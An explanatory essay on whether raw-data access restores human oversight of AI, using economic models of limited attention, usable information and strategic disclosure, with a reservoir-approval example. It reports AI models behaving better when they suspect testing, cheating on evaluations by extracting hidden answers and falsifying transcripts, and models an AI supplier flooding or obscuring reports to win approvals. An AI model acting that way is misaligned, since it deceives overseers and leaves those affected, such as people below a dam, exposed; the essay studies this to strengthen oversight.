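# Whether access to raw data restores human control over AI

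## What raw-data access is supposed to restore

Human oversight of AI gives a person or body, the overseer, the right to approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. It can fail when the system has more information about the task than the overseer and also supplies what the overseer reads. Suppose an official in a water ministry must approve a plan for releasing water from a chain of reservoirs over the winter. An AI system drew up the plan by forecasting the inflows, weighing flood risk against power generation and comparing thousands of schedules, far more work than the official could do herself. The same system then wrote her a four-page briefing. She can refuse to sign, but nearly everything she knows about reasons to refuse came from that briefing. If the system left out an inspection report on one of the dams, or made it sound routine, she will probably sign, even though she has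 the right to refuse.

One proposed remedy is to give her the raw data, meaning the evidence before anyone has selected from it or summarized it. That could be gauge readings and inspection reports, logs of the system's work, or even the model's internals. The system that wrote the briefing would then no longer be her only interpreter. An interpreter here is any person or system that selects, summarizes or explains evidence for an overseer.

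### Formal authority and real control

The official's problem is older than AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often control little of what it does. For the official, real control would mean that the decision changes when the evidence warrants it.

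Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who investigates several possible projects and recommends one. At the outset the projects look alike to both of them, and some are bad enough that neither would choose blind. The agent finds out what the projects are worth with probability e, the principal with probability E, and for each of them a higher probability costs more time and effort. The principal's best project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff is then

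E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The first term covers the case in which she has informed herself about the projects and picks the one that is best for her. The second covers the case in which only the agent is informed. He proposes his favourite and she approves it, because his proposal benefits her on average and choosing blindly herself might be ruinous. The last term, g(E), is the disutility of the effort she puts into informing herself.

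The principal keeps investigating until the marginal cost of learning more equals (1 − eα)·B, where e is the chance that the agent finds the answer and α, in the simplest version of the model, is the chance that both prefer the same project. If α is 0.9 and the agent finds the answer half the time, that quantity is 0.55B. If the agent always finds the answer, it drops to 0.1B. The principal therefore has less reason to check a more capable agent, even though his interests match hers no better. With α at 0.9, a principal who has not investigated will approve a project that is worthless to her one time in ten.

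Overload also weakens the principal's control. When she supervises many agents, the burden depends on how much she investigates in total, so she learns less about each and, in Aghion and Tirole's phrase, "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". Urgency has the same effect, because the sooner a decision loses its value, the sooner she stops investigating and signs off. Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist, had already observed in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Economists now study such choices using the theory of rational inattention, which holds that people weigh the benefit of learning more against the attention it requires. The principal can lose control in these ways even if she reasons correctly and has no automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output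 instead of looking for oneself.

In these terms, opening the raw data is an attempt to lower the cost g. Aghion and Tirole consider a case where the agent can share what he already knows, which makes the principal's own investigation easier, so she investigates more. But the agent gains from this only if β exceeds e, where β is the fraction of his own best outcome that he can expect when the principal picks her favourite. A well-informed agent whose interests diverge from hers therefore withholds what he knows. This is a decent argument for giving the overseer a right to access the data instead of leaving access to the discretion of whoever holds it.

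A footnote in the same paper shows how even an ignorant principal can get some use from her veto. If one of the serious projects would lose her money, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that the proposal is not that project. The proof has to be what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the other party can verify instantly and at no cost. Ten years of gauge readings from forty dams can be verified, but not for free, and the case for raw data depends on how expensive the checking is.

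### Who asks for access, and to what

The most developed proposals concern specialists who test AI models. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) objected that outside auditors of the leading models mostly had only black-box access, meaning they could send queries and look at the answers. They wanted auditors to have white-box access too, which means being able to inspect a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input), and to train it further. They also wanted what they called outside-the-box access, to the developer's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. They mainly argue that nobody can search the space of possible inputs by querying alone, so an auditor who can only query has to guess which inputs to try. The techniques they list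 support their conclusion that wider access allows "substantially more scrutiny" well, but that conclusion doesn't address whether anything changes as a result of what auditors find.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, partly on the ground that answers to queries are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice.

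That guarantee is weaker now, because recent models often recognise a test and some behave better in it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's model o3 in which researchers edited its chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only query the model could not have run this experiment. Apollo Research therefore asks that evaluators receive "at minimum, raw chain of thought access", together with activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It tests models for the large developers, so its request is partly self-interested, but the o3 results are hard to reconcile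 with relying on queries alone.

European law provides some of this access. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice. They propose three levels, from queries with minimal background information to full access to the model with comprehensive information. They also count time as a form of access, which is sensible because two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week with it. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) make the case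 for giving access to regulators who want to detect AI systems operating outside human control, because private companies hold many of the most telling traces, such as internal logs.

### Three kinds of raw data

These proposals would open quite different things, and the reservoir plan shows why it matters which.

Facts about the world are the gauge readings, inspection reports and cost figures that the plan is about. Most of them exist whether or not anyone uses an AI, and an official with some engineering knowledge could read them.

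Records of what the AI did include its logs, the commands it ran, the documents it opened and its chain of thought. They might show whether the system ever opened the dam inspection report. The chain of thought differs from the other records because the model writes it and it omits part of the computation behind the answer.

The model's internals are its weights and activations, which are very long lists of numbers. No one reads these like a report, and anyone who wants to learn something from them needs other software to translate them.

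The access proposals mainly cover a system's records and internals. These can reveal that the system is concealing what it is doing, which is a good reason to distrust its briefing. But they cannot settle whether the plan is sound, because a regulator could have every activation the model ever produced and still not know the state of the dam.

### From data to control

Raw data makes a difference to the official only if it is complete and authentic, someone reads and understands it, and that understanding can change the decision.

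Raw data can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with it. According to Apollo Research, when Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview, in 0.8% of cases the model wrote that it might be in a test, while tools that read its activations found unspoken signs of the same awareness in 6.5%. The full, unedited chain of thought would not have shown most of these cases.

People may not have time to read everything they are asked to oversee. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and the researchers set the time limit, so the results are weak evidence of how many errors people miss in real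 work. Bollinger and colleagues, drawing partly on 14 expert interviews, write that operators review outputs less critically as AI agents prove useful, as one would expect from Aghion and Tirole's formula.

Experts with access to raw data can also fail to understand it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the raw chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it tested the model and tried to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the cheating attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. All three figures came from the same runs, and METR considered none of them a robust measurement.

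In the same evaluation, the last step was missing even though the others were reasonably sound, because seeing the evidence gave METR no authority over what OpenAI did. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but still told readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

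*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects, which a stop button that does nothing would not provide. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which an exhausted or very bored person may lack. An overseer with fitting intentions wants to do the job properly.

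Epistemic access covers the first three steps from data to control, and causal power is the fourth. Self-control and fitting intentions correspond to none of these steps, and no amount of data will supply them. Advocates of raw data also tend to overlook that epistemic access requires enough knowledge from any source, so an honest summary could provide it. Sterz and colleagues list preselection among the aids to oversight, where a tool acting as an interpreter might clear the job applications that the AI evidently judged fairly and leave the person with fewer to examine. They also warn that seeing a system's output first can anchor a person's judgement, and mention letting people make up their own minds before they see it.

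Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues read "effectively" as a threshold that oversight measures must reach. On their account, an official who has a veto but receives a misleading briefing would fall below it, because she has causal power without epistemic access. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise make intervention depend on both understanding and control, and warn of an "illusion of human control" where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

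### The two doubts

Access to raw data may not restore control, for two reasons. First, people with ordinary time and skill may be unable to understand raw data without an interpreter. In that case, the official who receives forty boxes of gauge readings will go back to the briefing. Second, if she asks an AI system to read the boxes for her, that system chooses what she sees, and its summary may steer her as the briefing did.

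Specialists have already faced both difficulties at once. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dealt with a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. The investigators obtained about 1,300 raw transcripts, some of which the agents had partly falsified, and had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". The official has less time and training than the investigators had. A second AI would help her only if its omissions differ from those of the system that wrote the plan, or if she can catch them by opening a few of the boxes herself.

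## Models of a reader with limited attention and skill

Even if the data is complete and accurate, nobody wants the official to miss anything, and she reasons correctly about what she reads, she still has to decide how much to read. Economic theory explains fairly precisely when she will read none of it.

### Measuring attention

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, treated a person as a communication channel with limited capacity, much like a telephone line. What the person does can depend on the world only through what the channel carries. He measured the flow by mutual information, which is the drop in uncertainty about the state of the world that comes from perceiving something. The uncertainty of a belief is its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of state i. Mutual information is then

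I = H(before looking) − average H(after looking)

The unit of information is the bit with base-2 logarithms and the nat with natural logarithms. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If one plan in a hundred is bad, the question "is this plan bad?" has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, because the answer is nearly always no. A question with even odds has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

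A later paper, *Rational Inattention* (Sims 2006), separated the cost of bringing information to a person (newspaper subscriptions, telephone lines, internet connections) from the cost of turning it into a decision. Sims expected the first, which he called the wiring cost, to be small next to the second for most individuals. Opening the raw data to the official mostly reduces wiring costs. Sims also set apart information that somebody has to produce by investigation, such as the result of a clinical trial. A trial and a glance out of the window for rain can each yield one bit, so counting bits doesn't help anyone decide whether to run the trial. If nobody has inspected the dam, its condition also has to be found out by investigation.

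Sims gave his reader a fixed capacity, which is an upper limit on mutual information. Most later work instead subtracts a set amount from the reader's utility for each unit of information. For a single decision, the two versions lead to the same behaviour if the amount subtracted per unit equals the value to the reader of slightly more capacity. If the decision changes, behaviour can differ. When the stakes fall, a reader with a fixed capacity reserved for one task will keep using it as long as there is something useful left to learn, whereas a reader who loses utility for each unit will use less.

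*Rational Inattention*, a review by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), treats a price on attention as more realistic than a fixed limit. It also describes a model of financial contagion in which trouble in one market draws investors' attention away from a healthy one, and that model works only with a fixed limit. An official who supervises thirty AI systems probably falls between the two cases. She can work late, but a crisis at one reservoir still takes hours away from the others.

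### When a reader learns nothing

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how someone who pays k per nat chooses from a list of options. They motivate the price by imagining that she asks yes-or-no questions and pays for each, since the expected number of questions is proportional to the mutual information. She can ask whatever she likes. Her best strategy makes the probability of choosing option i, when the true payoffs are v, equal to

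P(i given v) = Pᵢ·exp(vᵢ/k) / Σⱼ Pⱼ·exp(vⱼ/k)

Here Pᵢ is how often she picks option i across all the cases she might face. It reflects what she believed before reading, and she sets it when she plans what to look for. As k approaches zero, she always picks the best option, and when k is very high, she picks whatever looked best before she read.

Dean (2022) points out in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2* that always choosing the same option satisfies the rule under any circumstances, even when reading would clearly benefit the reader. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, supplied conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for optimal choice. Always taking option a without reading is optimal only if, for every other option b, the average of exp(u(b)/k) / exp(u(a)/k) over the possible states is at most 1, where u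 is the payoff in each state and the reader's prior beliefs give the weights.

Now let the official's ministry send her thousands of routine release orders, each written by the AI system. A share p of them is bad. Approving a bad order costs L = 20, blocking a good one costs c = 1, and a correct decision costs nothing. For approving everything unread, the alternative to test is blocking. On a good order the ratio is exp(−c/k), because blocking loses c. On a bad one it is exp(L/k), because blocking avoids L. So she approves everything unread if

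(1 − p)·exp(−c/k) + p·exp(L/k) ≤ 1

which rearranges to

p ≤ (1 − exp(−c/k)) / (exp(L/k) − exp(−c/k))

With k = 5 the right-hand side is 0.1813 / 53.78, or about 1 in 297. With k = 2 it is about 1 in 56,000. The formula also gives sensible results at the extremes. If reading takes no effort, the threshold falls to zero. As the effort required grows without limit, the threshold rises to c/(L + c), or 1 in 21, the point at which a person who could not read at all would switch from approving everything to blocking everything.

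The same test, applied to blocking everything unread, gives an upper threshold of about 18% when k = 5. Between the two thresholds, she reads a little and still makes mistakes. At p = 1% she approves 96.3% of all orders, and Matějka and McKay's rule then gives a 97% chance that she approves a good order and a 32% chance that she approves a bad one. She can do no better when k = 5. Removing all doubt about an order would take 0.056 nats on average, which would reduce her payoff by 0.28, more than the 0.20 she expects to lose by approving it unread.

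### What happens as the AI improves

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal also checks a more capable agent less, but this model shows how much of the improvement is lost because of the reduced checking. The figures below are for 10,000 orders.

| Share of orders that are bad | Bad orders | Orders blocked, k = 5 | Bad orders approved, k = 5 | Bad orders approved, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
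| 10% | 1,000 | 5,349 | 16 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 100 | 367 | 32 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 300 | 33 | 0 | 33 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.18 |

At k = 5, the system's failure rate falls by a factor of thirty between the first row and the third, but the number of bad orders that go through doubles. As long as the official reads at all, she reads just enough to keep bad orders at 1 in 297 of those she approves, whatever share the AI produces. Dean calls this "locally invariant posteriors". A better AI therefore lets her read less and approve more, but each approval is as risky as before. Approvals become safer only once the failure rate is so low that she has stopped reading.

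She is not making a mistake, because her total loss, counting errors and attention together, falls from 0.76 per order in the first row to 0.07 in the third. But the people who live below the dam are harmed by bad approvals and do none of the reading, and the third row is worse for them than the first.

Whether she reads also depends heavily on her own stake. If she bears only half of the loss from a bad approval, so that L is 10 for her, she stops reading once fewer than 1 order in 36 is bad, rather than 1 in 297. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss a related result, that people with limited liability prepare less for rare disasters than would be efficient.

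The actions open to an official also affect whether she looks for information. In one of Matějka and McKay's problems, a person who thinks one state of the world very likely takes a safe option without reading anything. Matějka and McKay then add an option that brings a large gain in the likely state and an equally large loss in the other. Finding out which state holds is now worthwhile, and once the person knows, she sometimes picks a third option that was available from the start but that she had never chosen. An official who can only approve or block orders might start reading if she could also have the reservoir drained, and she might then block more orders as well.

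### More data or cheaper data

In the worked example, the official already has access to everything and can learn whatever she is willing to put in the effort to learn, so another forty boxes would change nothing. Lowering k, the effort that learning takes, has a large effect. When 1 order in 300 is bad, cutting k from 5 to 2 reduces the bad orders she approves from 33 in 10,000 to fewer than 1, though she also blocks about 51 good orders that she would otherwise have approved.

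A case in Dean's lecture shows why extra data can go unread even when the reader is looking for something specific. The reader has to pick the one good option from several. She considers only the options whose prior probability of being good exceeds a cutoff, and learns nothing about the rest. Suppose the official knows that one of four gauges is faulty, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and that naming the right one is worth 1.4 times the effort of acquiring one nat of information. Under Dean's formula, she investigates the first two and ignores the others, although there is a 20% chance that one of those is faulty. If the effort per nat halves, she investigates the third gauge as well. Publishing ten more years of readings from the fourth gauge would not lead her to consider it unless they also changed her suspicions or made it easier to check.

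Field evidence mostly agrees with the direction these models predict. Maćkowiak and colleagues review surveys in which researchers gave randomly chosen respondents facts that were already public, such as recent inflation figures. The respondents changed their beliefs, which suggests that they had not been paying attention to those facts before. In one survey, managers of New Zealand firms who lowered their inflation expectations then reduced employment and investment relative to their earlier plans. The data was already public, but it affected their decisions only after someone selected a few figures and showed them. Making data readable can therefore help people use it, but it can also give a lot of influence to whoever selects the figures.

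In a field experiment described in the same review, Bartoš and colleagues measured attention directly. They answered job and rental advertisements under invented names and tracked whether the recipient opened the link to the applicant's résumé or website. Employers, who rejected most applicants, paid less attention to those from negatively stereotyped groups. Landlords, who accepted most applicants, paid more attention to those groups because they were looking for people to turn away. Maćkowiak and colleagues conclude that supplying more information about each individual is not enough to reduce discrimination, since the decision-maker may not read it. An overseer who approves nearly everything is in a similar position to the landlords, so she will look hardest at systems with a bad reputation and open few files from the one she trusts.

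The exact thresholds are less certain. In an experiment reported in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, Caplin and Dean found that when accuracy pays more, people's mistakes change less than the model implies. The formula puts the stakes and the effort of attention inside an exponential, so a modest cut in k moves the threshold from 1 in 297 to 1 in 56,000. The shift would be much smaller for people who respond less to incentives. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, by Caplin, Dean and Leahy, therefore treats the entropy-based model as an ideal form of attention and offers generalisations that allow for weaker responses to incentives.

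### The interpreter hidden in the model

A deeper problem with applying these numbers to raw data is that the reader in the model can obtain any piece of information in any form. The official can in effect ask whether an order is unsafe and spend attention only on the answer. An official who has only gauge readings has no one to answer that question.

In some experiments, subjects see a hundred red and blue balls on a screen and have to judge how many there are of each colour. Telling 49 red balls from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, but an entropy-based attention cost is the same for both tasks if the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. Maćkowiak and colleagues observe that entropy would describe the task better if subjects could ask someone knowledgeable which colour was more common. In effect, the standard model, which uses this cost, assumes that the reader already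 has an honest interpreter.

Without one, the official has to read the file before she gets any answer. Suppose the effort of opening a file and working through it is 0.5, in the same units as L. She will read only if p·L exceeds 0.5, so she stops when fewer than 1 order in 40 is bad. This still assumes that she understands what she reads.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to describe that last step. Shannon's theory, from which Sims took his measure, puts no limit on how much computation the receiver can do. An encrypted message therefore contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, since with unlimited computation anyone could decrypt it. Xu and colleagues replace this ideal receiver with one who can use only a certain set of prediction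 methods, which they call V. Let Y be what the reader wants to know and X the data. Each method f in V turns the data into a probability for every possible value of Y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best method available to her:

H_V(Y given X) = the smallest average of −log f[X](Y), over all f in V

The usable information, or V-information, is how much the data improves her best prediction:

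I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y given nothing) − H_V(Y given X)

If V, the set of methods the reader can use, contains every possible method, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V is small, V-information can be close to zero even when the data fully determines the answer.

If a file records whether a dam passed its inspection, and both answers are equally likely, an official who reads it in plain text gains one bit of usable information. If the file is encrypted with a strong cipher, she gains practically nothing until someone decrypts it. A poorly written report might let her answer correctly nine times in ten, which would give her about 0.53 bits. A compressed file is as unreadable by eye as an encrypted one, but ordinary software can unpack it.

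Encryption is an extreme case, but information can also be hard to extract from ordinary data. Suppose one gauge sits above a sluice gate and another below it. Each reads high on half of all days, independently of the other, and the gate is jammed on exactly the days when they disagree. A reader who looks at each gauge's column of readings separately can predict the jams no better than chance. The two columns together determine whether the gate is jammed, so they hold one bit per day in Shannon's sense, but she can't use any of it. If a program adds a third column marking the days when the gauges disagree, she can use the whole bit, even though the new column only restates information already in the file.

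In Shannon's theory, the data processing inequality states that no computation on data can increase its mutual information with anything else. Xu and colleagues show that computation can increase V-information, and they regard this as an advantage because it explains why extracting features from raw pixels helps an image classifier. The objection that a summary can only lose information therefore holds for Shannon information, but a summary can still give the official far more usable information than the raw data.

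Whether she has to trust the program is a separate matter. Xu and colleagues use RSA, a cipher whose public key lets anyone encrypt a message. With textbook RSA, a reader who receives a decrypted message can encrypt it again and compare the result with the original ciphertext, which is far easier than breaking the cipher. She can check the sluice-gate column almost as easily, by comparing a few rows. Results that can be checked this way are close to what Aghion and Tirole called hard information. A four-page briefing on forty boxes of readings has no comparable test, because nobody can reconstruct the boxes from the briefing to see what it left out.

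The framework has limits when the reader is a person. Xu and colleagues prove that V-information can be estimated reliably from a sample of cases, but only for someone who has specified V, the set of methods the reader can use. They apply it to machine-learning tasks such as reconstructing gene networks, and nobody has specified V for a water official. V also treats each method as either available or not, so it leaves out effort, which is the subject of the attention models. Training the official would enlarge V, better formatting would change X, and either might help more than extra boxes.

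Xu and colleagues also require that the reader can always ignore the data and predict as if she had never seen it. V-information is therefore never negative, so on this account more data cannot hurt on average, though it can still hurt in individual cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a pointwise version of the measure, calculated for one case at a time, which is negative when a predictor would have done better on that case without the input. It is negative, for example, when a misleading line in a log leads a reader to the wrong conclusion.

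### Fatigue, misreading and unknown odds

In the worked example, the thousandth order of the day takes as much attention per nat as the first. Maćkowiak and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue would make the attention required rise faster than the amount of information processed. The official would then read less than the formula predicts near the end of a long queue, and the sequence in which files reach her would matter. They also expect the theory to fit best when decisions are repeated and people have had time to learn what to look at. It fits sudden, unfamiliar decisions poorly, and those probably include the emergencies in which an overseer matters most.

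The official in these models makes mistakes, but she chooses how precisely to look and knows how far to trust what she sees. The attention models therefore leave out confident misreading, as when someone misreads a unit or a date without realizing it. They also leave out METR's difficulty in deciding whether a run in which the AI cheated should count as a success. People also don't always look where it would benefit them. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite studies of investors who log in to their accounts less often after the market has fallen, apparently to avoid bad news. An overseer who approved a project herself might have similar reasons not to open the file on how it went. These problems can arise even when no one is trying to hide the bad order by flooding her with documents.

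The most important assumption for AI oversight is that the official knows p. The theory allows her to be wrong, but Maćkowiak and colleagues warn that a wrong prior does extra damage here because it also misdirects attention. Suppose k is 5 and she believes that 1 order in 1,000 is bad when the true rate is 1 in 50. She reads nothing and approves all 20 of the bad orders in the next thousand. If she had known the true rate, she would have caught about 17 of them. Unless a bad order causes visible harm, she can discover her mistake only by reading orders she expects to be fine. A fixed rule of random sampling would make her do this.

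## Models of a data supplier who wants something missed

The official may get her data from a party that gains when she approves, such as a company selling a reservoir plan or an AI system whose developers trained it on how often officials accept its orders. Economists have studied this problem mostly with sellers and consumers. In their models, the supplier usually doesn't lie, but it chooses what to disclose, in how much detail, and how much other material to send with it.

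### Recommendations and detail

*Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) models a sender with information and a receiver who chooses whether to approve or refuse. Approving is worth s to the receiver, which may be positive or negative, and refusing is worth nothing. Before anyone knows s, the sender commits to a rule that turns each possible s into a signal x. The receiver knows the rule and decides how closely to look at the signal. She then approves or refuses based on her perception of the signal, m, which may be mistaken. The sender gets α if she approves, plus β times her payoff. If α is zero, the sender shares her aims, and if β is zero, it cares only about approval.

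The effort of looking is proportional to the mutual information between signal and perception, which has two parts:

I(x; m) = I(s; m) + I(x; m given s)

I(s; m) measures how much the official learns about the order. The other term measures the attention she spends on features of the message unrelated to the order. In the simpler attention models, she could ask any question about the order itself. Here she can learn only from the message she receives, so the sender decides which distinctions she can find in it.

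When a sender shares the receiver's aims, neither full disclosure nor a bare recommendation is best in general. The receiver would sometimes ignore a bare recommendation, as Bloedel and Segal (2021) point out in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*. According to Bloedel, in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, the sender does best by giving a definite recommendation where the right action is clear and full detail where it is a closer call. Grouping medium-stakes cases with high-stakes ones makes the receiver read the medium-stakes ones more carefully. A sender with different aims from the receiver may gain by giving detail about the cases where they disagree, because the receiver then makes more mistakes in those cases.

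The ministry's release orders illustrate both results. As before, 1 order in 100 is bad and blocking a good order costs 1, but now half of the bad orders would cost 10 and the other half 30. The AI can either mark each order "safe" or "unsafe" or report its exact cost, and both reports are truthful. The figures are for 10,000 orders, and k is again the effort per nat.

| Effort per nat | Form of the report | Bad orders approved | Total cost of errors |
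|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | Safe or unsafe | 0.17 | 157 |
| k = 2 | Exact cost | 11 | 250 |
| k = 5 | Safe or unsafe | 32 | 949 |
| k = 5 | Exact cost | 44 | 763 |

When k is 2, the two labels lead her to treat every unsafe order as if it would cost 20, and she catches nearly all of them. If she gets exact costs instead, she is less careful with the orders that would cost 10 and approves 11 of the 50. An AI that shares her aims would therefore give her the labels. When k is 5, she can't guard well against every unsafe order, and exact costs let her concentrate on the worst ones, so the same AI would give her exact costs. An AI that aims only for approvals would give her exact costs in both cases, because she then approves more orders overall, including more bad ones.

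Seeing the exact costs never leaves the official worse off, once her own effort is counted. She could always treat them as two labels, with no extra effort, and she does otherwise only when that is better for her. The extra errors at k = 2 harm the people below the dam.

Full disclosure is always best for a sender who shares the receiver's aims if the receiver has a fixed capacity for information, because she then has no effort to save and may as well have everything to choose from. It is also always best if there are only two possible states, so if every bad order had been equally harmful, a well-meaning AI could have done no better than to disclose everything. Bloedel and Segal show that full disclosure can be strictly worse with three or more states. The case for simple messages therefore depends on how varied the decisions are and on whether the official can cut back her reading.

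### Whether the supplier wants her to read

The supplier's strategy depends on what the official would do if she left the file unread. If she would refuse approval, the supplier has to get her attention. In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024), the receiver's only choice about attention is the probability that she sees the signal, and a higher probability takes more effort. The sender wants her approval whatever the facts are, but doesn't know how good a plan must be for her to accept it or how much effort reading takes her. If the distribution of her possible standards has a single peak, the sender can do no better than to report the exact quality of plans below some cutoff and give all plans above it the same favourable label.

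An AI can get more plans approved by hiding good news. Suppose a plan's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the official approves only if she expects at least 0.6. If reading the data takes her no effort, the AI reports the exact quality of plans below 0.2 and describes the rest as "above 0.2". Plans above 0.2 average 0.6, so she approves all of them, which is 80% of all plans. She would have refused half of these if she had known their exact quality.

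But a reader who is only just persuaded gains nothing by reading. If seeing the report takes effort worth 0.02, the AI has to raise the cutoff to about 0.25 to give her a reason to look, and approvals fall to 75%. Dall'Ara proves more generally that the sender reveals more when attention takes a small effort than when it takes none. Bloedel and Segal likewise find that disclosure tends to become more informative as attention takes more effort.

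An overseer of a fairly reliable AI system is usually in the opposite position. She may well approve its orders unread, and then the supplier gains from being ignored. The supplier may even be able to make reading harder. *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) models a firm that chooses how much effort its product information takes to process. Suppose 1 order in 100 is bad, each bad order again costs 20, and the AI can raise k from 5 to 8 by writing worse reports. The official then stops reading and approves all 100 bad orders in 10,000, instead of 32 of them. Making everything unreadable isn't always the firm's best policy, though. Linhares and Monte find that the firm may instead encourage partial learning, which keeps up sales while the consumer still makes mistakes.

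### Flooding

In Bloedel and Segal's model, padding a message with irrelevant material achieves nothing, because the receiver can ignore it without effort. Real readers have to open a document to find out that it is irrelevant. Persson (2018), in *Attention manipulation and information overload*, includes this effort in a model of a consumer and a firm, which she calls the expert.

The consumer is considering a product with one aspect that matters to her and any number that don't, and she doesn't know which one matters. The expert gets a fixed benefit if she buys. With a little effort, the expert can send her a cue that announces one aspect, and it can send more than one cue. She can make some effort to process a cue and learn whether the aspect is relevant. She then chooses at most two aspects to study properly. She is more likely to learn the truth about an aspect if she pays more attention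 to it and if the expert puts more effort into explaining it.

If the buyer would not buy without more information, the expert points her to the most promising aspects and explains them well. If she is already inclined to buy, more information can only put her off, so the expert sends no cues. If a law then requires the expert to disclose the relevant aspect, it complies but adds many irrelevant cues. As cues become easier to send, the expert sends more of them, and the buyer has less chance of finding the relevant one and less reason to look. In the limit, she knows as little as she did before the law.

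Suppose the official's file on each order must contain the dam inspection report, which has a 10% chance of describing a defect that makes the order unsafe. Approving an unsafe order is a loss of 20, so reading the report is worth 2 to her. Opening a document takes effort worth 0.1, and she can't recognise the report until she opens it. If the file holds N documents in random order, she opens (N + 1)/2 of them on average to find it, which takes effort worth 0.05·(N + 1).

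With 10 documents the search takes 0.55, and with 38 it takes 1.95. In both cases she reads until she finds the report, and she catches every defect. With 40 documents the search would take 2.05, which is more than the report is worth to her, so she opens nothing. She then approves 100 unsafe orders in 1,000, although every file contains the report she needed.

Suppose an approval is worth 5 to the supplier. With an honest one-document file, the supplier loses one approval in ten, or 0.5 per order. Adding 39 documents to avoid that loss is worthwhile if each takes less than about 0.013 to produce, roughly an eighth of the effort of opening one. A firm that employs people to write documents might not bother, but an AI system can generate text for almost nothing.

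The sharp drop between 38 and 40 documents occurs because she can search for as long as it is worthwhile. If she has time for exactly five documents per file, her chance of finding the report declines smoothly as the file grows, to 25% with 20 documents and 5% with 100. In either case, a keyword search would defeat crude padding, so the supplier would need documents that resemble the report, such as inspection reports on forty minor structures.

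Persson's main real-world example is American bank fees. The Pew Health Group examined checking accounts at the ten largest banks and found that the median disclosure statement was 111 pages long. That fits the model, but lawyers also write long documents for other reasons, so length is weak evidence of a wish to hide something. *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention* uses a different model, in which a rule requiring more disclosure can make observers' beliefs less accurate, and disclosure on one subject can crowd out disclosure on an unrelated one.

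### Complexity

Requiring a short, clear format, the obvious remedy for flooding, can fail if the firm is free to redesign the product. In Persson's last result, the firm must send every relevant cue, but it can split one component of the product's value into many, or add components that cancel out, as long as the total stays the same. Persson's example is a landlord who replaces a single rent with separate charges for maintenance, utilities, parking and laundry. The consumer can still study only two components. If she is inclined to accept and splitting is cheap enough, the firm keeps splitting until nothing she could learn from two components would change her mind. She ends up exactly as well off as if she had no information, even though every disclosure is accurate and easy to read.

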